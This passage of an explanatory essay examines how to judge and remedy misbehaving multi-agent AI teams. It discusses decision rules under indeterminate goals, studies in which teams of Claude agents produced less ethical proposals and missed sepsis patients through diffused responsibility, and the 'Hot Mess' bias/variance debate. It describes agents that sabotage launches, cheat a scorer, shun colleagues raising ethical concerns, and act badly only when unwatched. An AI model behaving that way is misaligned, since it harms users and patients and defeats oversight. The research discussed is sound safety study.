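
Suppose the payments company is thinking of selling its team of six agents to other firms. Three profiles of the team are acceptable. Releasing it gains 10 on the two profiles on which it wants to ship sound software, and loses 100 on a third, on which it wants to block its users' launches. Holding it back gives 0 on every profile. The company could also run a small trial with one customer, which would gain 4 on the first two profiles and lose 5 on the third:

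| Option | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 | −26.7 |
| Small trial | 4 | 4 | −5 | −5 | 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad, so the company should hold the team back. Averaging with equal weights also rejects a full release, because (10 + 10 − 100)/3 is about −26.7, but it ranks the trial above holding back.

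The equal weights make sense as probabilities if one profile is true and nobody has any idea which. If none is true, none can have a one-in-three chance of being true. Counting profiles is an unreliable way to set weights in any case. An engineer could split the third profile in two, according to whether the team blocks launches to protect its own role or to help a competitor. The average for a full release would then fall to (10 + 10 − 100 − 100)/4 = −45, even though the team hasn't changed.

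The weights could instead be estimates of how likely the team is to act as each profile predicts. If the third profile predicts that the team will sabotage a launch, the managers can estimate the chance of sabotage, because it will either happen or not. A full release is worthwhile on average only if they put that chance below 1 in 11.

Forecasts don't help if all three profiles predict the same conduct and the company objects to the third goal in itself. It may have promised customers agents that want to help them, for example. The loss then depends on something indeterminate, as it does in the main example that Williams discusses. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself, and he can either make an investment that will benefit Omega or spend the money on a party now:

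| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Party | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had an even chance of surviving, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and the party would have one of −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities for combining the columns.

Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which permits an option if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Under this rule, Alpha may choose either option. The managers may release the team, which is best on two profiles, or hold it back, which is best on the third. The rule forbids the trial, because it isn't best on any profile. Williams describes this opposition to compromise as characteristic of the theory.

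Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which people choose arbitrarily and the chance of each option equals the share of sharpenings that favour it. If the three profiles have equal weight, there is a two in three chance that the managers would release the team. That chance would be the same if the loss rose from 100 to a million, because the rule doesn't depend on how much is at stake. This makes it a poor rule for decisions about safety. Williams doesn't claim that one treatment suits every kind of indeterminacy.

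The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule is to take the options that are best on some sharpening and choose, roughly, the one with the best worst case. By this rule, the managers should hold back. Williams suggests that people may have to follow it to avoid a charge of recklessness. That is a reasonable demand on a company if its customers would bear most of the loss.

No theory has won general acceptance. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, surveys three kinds of theory about what to do when morality gives no determinate answer, and concludes that it's too early to know which will succeed. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing answers to the related question of whether an option is worth choosing when it is indeterminate whether it is permissible. The managers therefore needn't give up the trial just because Caprice forbids it. If the profiles are only underdetermined, the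 trial may also show which of them is correct.

### Whether well-behaved members make a well-behaved group

The managers could also judge the group's members and structure instead of trying to find its goals. But recent experiments show that a team often doesn't behave well even when each of its agents behaves well alone.

Shen and colleagues gave teams and single agents two software tasks and ten requests for business proposals. They based the requests on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, a goal that had led the lender Countrywide Financial into discriminatory lending and a $335 million settlement. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals served the business goals better but scored 2.92 points lower than single agents' proposals on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, which raised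 their scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that attempted the task. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

The records suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore ethics. When other agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues sometimes stopped emailing them.

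With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared for the proposals and the sepsis program but was as large as before for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues generally found no gap for OpenAI's models, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics alone and in teams.

The problem persisted in some later Claude models. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues measured a gap of about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. Each team had one project manager and eight coders. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. A coder might notice that the program misses patients but leave the fault alone because it is in someone else's part of the code.

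Across the five models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This drop doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the difference, and in the news task they consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

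The interventions are better evidence, because the researchers decided who was responsible for safety. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety document and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any file.

The effect of the rest of a team's structure is less clear. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that this structure matters more than the members' alignment, and reports that changing the order of the agents' roles can dramatically change the result. But when Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and connections of 90 teams, the gap didn't depend strongly on these features.

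Groups can also differ from their members in ways that are not clearly better or worse. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) cites evidence that groups of three language models make more utilitarian moral judgments than single models. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) notes that a group can show a bias that none of its members shows individually.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of this kind don't establish that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments show that safety training for individual models doesn't guarantee good group behaviour, but not the stronger claim that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned group.

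A sepsis team could miss many patients even if no agent wanted that. If alignment required only good goals, such a team might count as aligned. An inspector who judges the team's structure would notice that nobody was responsible for the patients. But she also has to judge the members, and their goals can be as indeterminate as the group's.

### Steady goals and inconsistency

A collective may also do harm without having any stable goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave inconsistently. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

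$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's error-incoherence. Suppose three teams should each launch a program on a set day:

| Launch date over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
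|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 days late | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 days early or 3 days late, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| On time or 6 days late, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the greater the share of their error that came from variance. Within one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

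Critics on the forum LessWrong disputed this conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that a model can score as highly incoherent while making almost no errors, if most of those few errors come from variance. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

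*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about long reasoning. Harder questions call for more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found the longer ones less consistent. But a long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, in which case the inconsistency would come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

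Even a perfect measure of bias wouldn't identify a bad goal, because a team that is always three days late might want to block launches or might always overestimate the same danger. High variance doesn't rule out a bad goal either, since a team that wants to block launches may succeed only when nobody is watching.

The Hugging Face attack seems more systematic than random, because hundreds of agents kept looking for ways to cheat. Hägele and colleagues allow for such cases. They believe their own tasks involved little error in what the training rewarded, but they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve.

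### Remedies for different profiles

People can agree that a collective has behaved badly and still need to know why before they can correct it. If the release team keeps delaying launches, the right remedy depends on the cause, and a remedy for the wrong cause may do nothing or make matters worse:

| Cause of the delay | Remedy | Risk if the managers have the wrong cause |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | Prove that the records are safe and update the shared file | Agents that want to block launches find another pretext |
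| A bad goal | Retrain or replace the agents | Agents that sincerely feared for the records learn to ignore signs of danger |
| No shared goal | Change the incentives and make one agent responsible for the whole launch | If all the agents want to block launches, so does the one in charge |
| Inconsistency | Make several independent attempts and combine them | If the attempts share a false belief, they repeat the same mistake |

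Hägele and colleagues tested the last remedy on science questions. Averaging several answers divided the variance by roughly the number of answers, so the average of four had about a quarter of the variance of a single answer, but the bias stayed the same. The remedy is less practical for actions, because a team usually can't undo a launch and try again.

If several profiles remain acceptable, the managers can start with remedies that are easy to reverse, such as correcting the file and putting one agent in charge, and retrain the agents only if the delays continue. They should still consider what a correction will reveal, since the truth about the scorer would probably have helped the Hugging Face attackers cheat sooner.

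### Blaming a collective or its developer

Blame often depends on why someone acted. Suppose a collective deletes customers' records. On one acceptable profile it acted out of malice, on another it made an honest mistake, and no fact makes either profile the correct one. Nobody is then entitled to accuse it of malice. Accusing it of carelessness may still be fair if, on every acceptable profile, the collective ignored a clear warning. Both accusations assume that the collective is an agent. If it resembles the selfish drivers who crowd onto one road, it has no goal or plan of its own to blame it for.

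Blaming the members can be difficult too. If any one of three reviewers could have stopped a harmful change, each can point out that the other two could have done so. Srinivasan and colleagues distinguish their idea of diffused responsibility, which concerns how agents behave, from Naumov and Tao's formal one, which concerns blame for outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. But Naumov and Tao similarly conclude that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent the problem.

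A developer's responsibility depends much less on finding the right profile, because the developer decides what to test, what permissions to grant and whether to release the system. OpenAI, for example, is responsible for having let its agents share a software store, whatever the agents wanted. Indeterminacy can strengthen the case against a developer. If engineers have told the developer that they can't rule out a dangerous profile, the developer can't excuse a release by saying that nobody had proved the collective misaligned.

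A developer also should not switch profiles when it is convenient. Suppose a company relies on a favourable profile in March to advertise its agents as aligned. In June, after an accident and with no new evidence about the agents' goals, it blames their bad intentions. Williams holds that when people resolve an indeterminate matter arbitrarily, their choice constrains what they may choose later. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to this theory and denies that rationality fundamentally requires consistency over time. Customers can hold the company to its March claim without settling that dispute, because they relied on that claim when they bought the agents.
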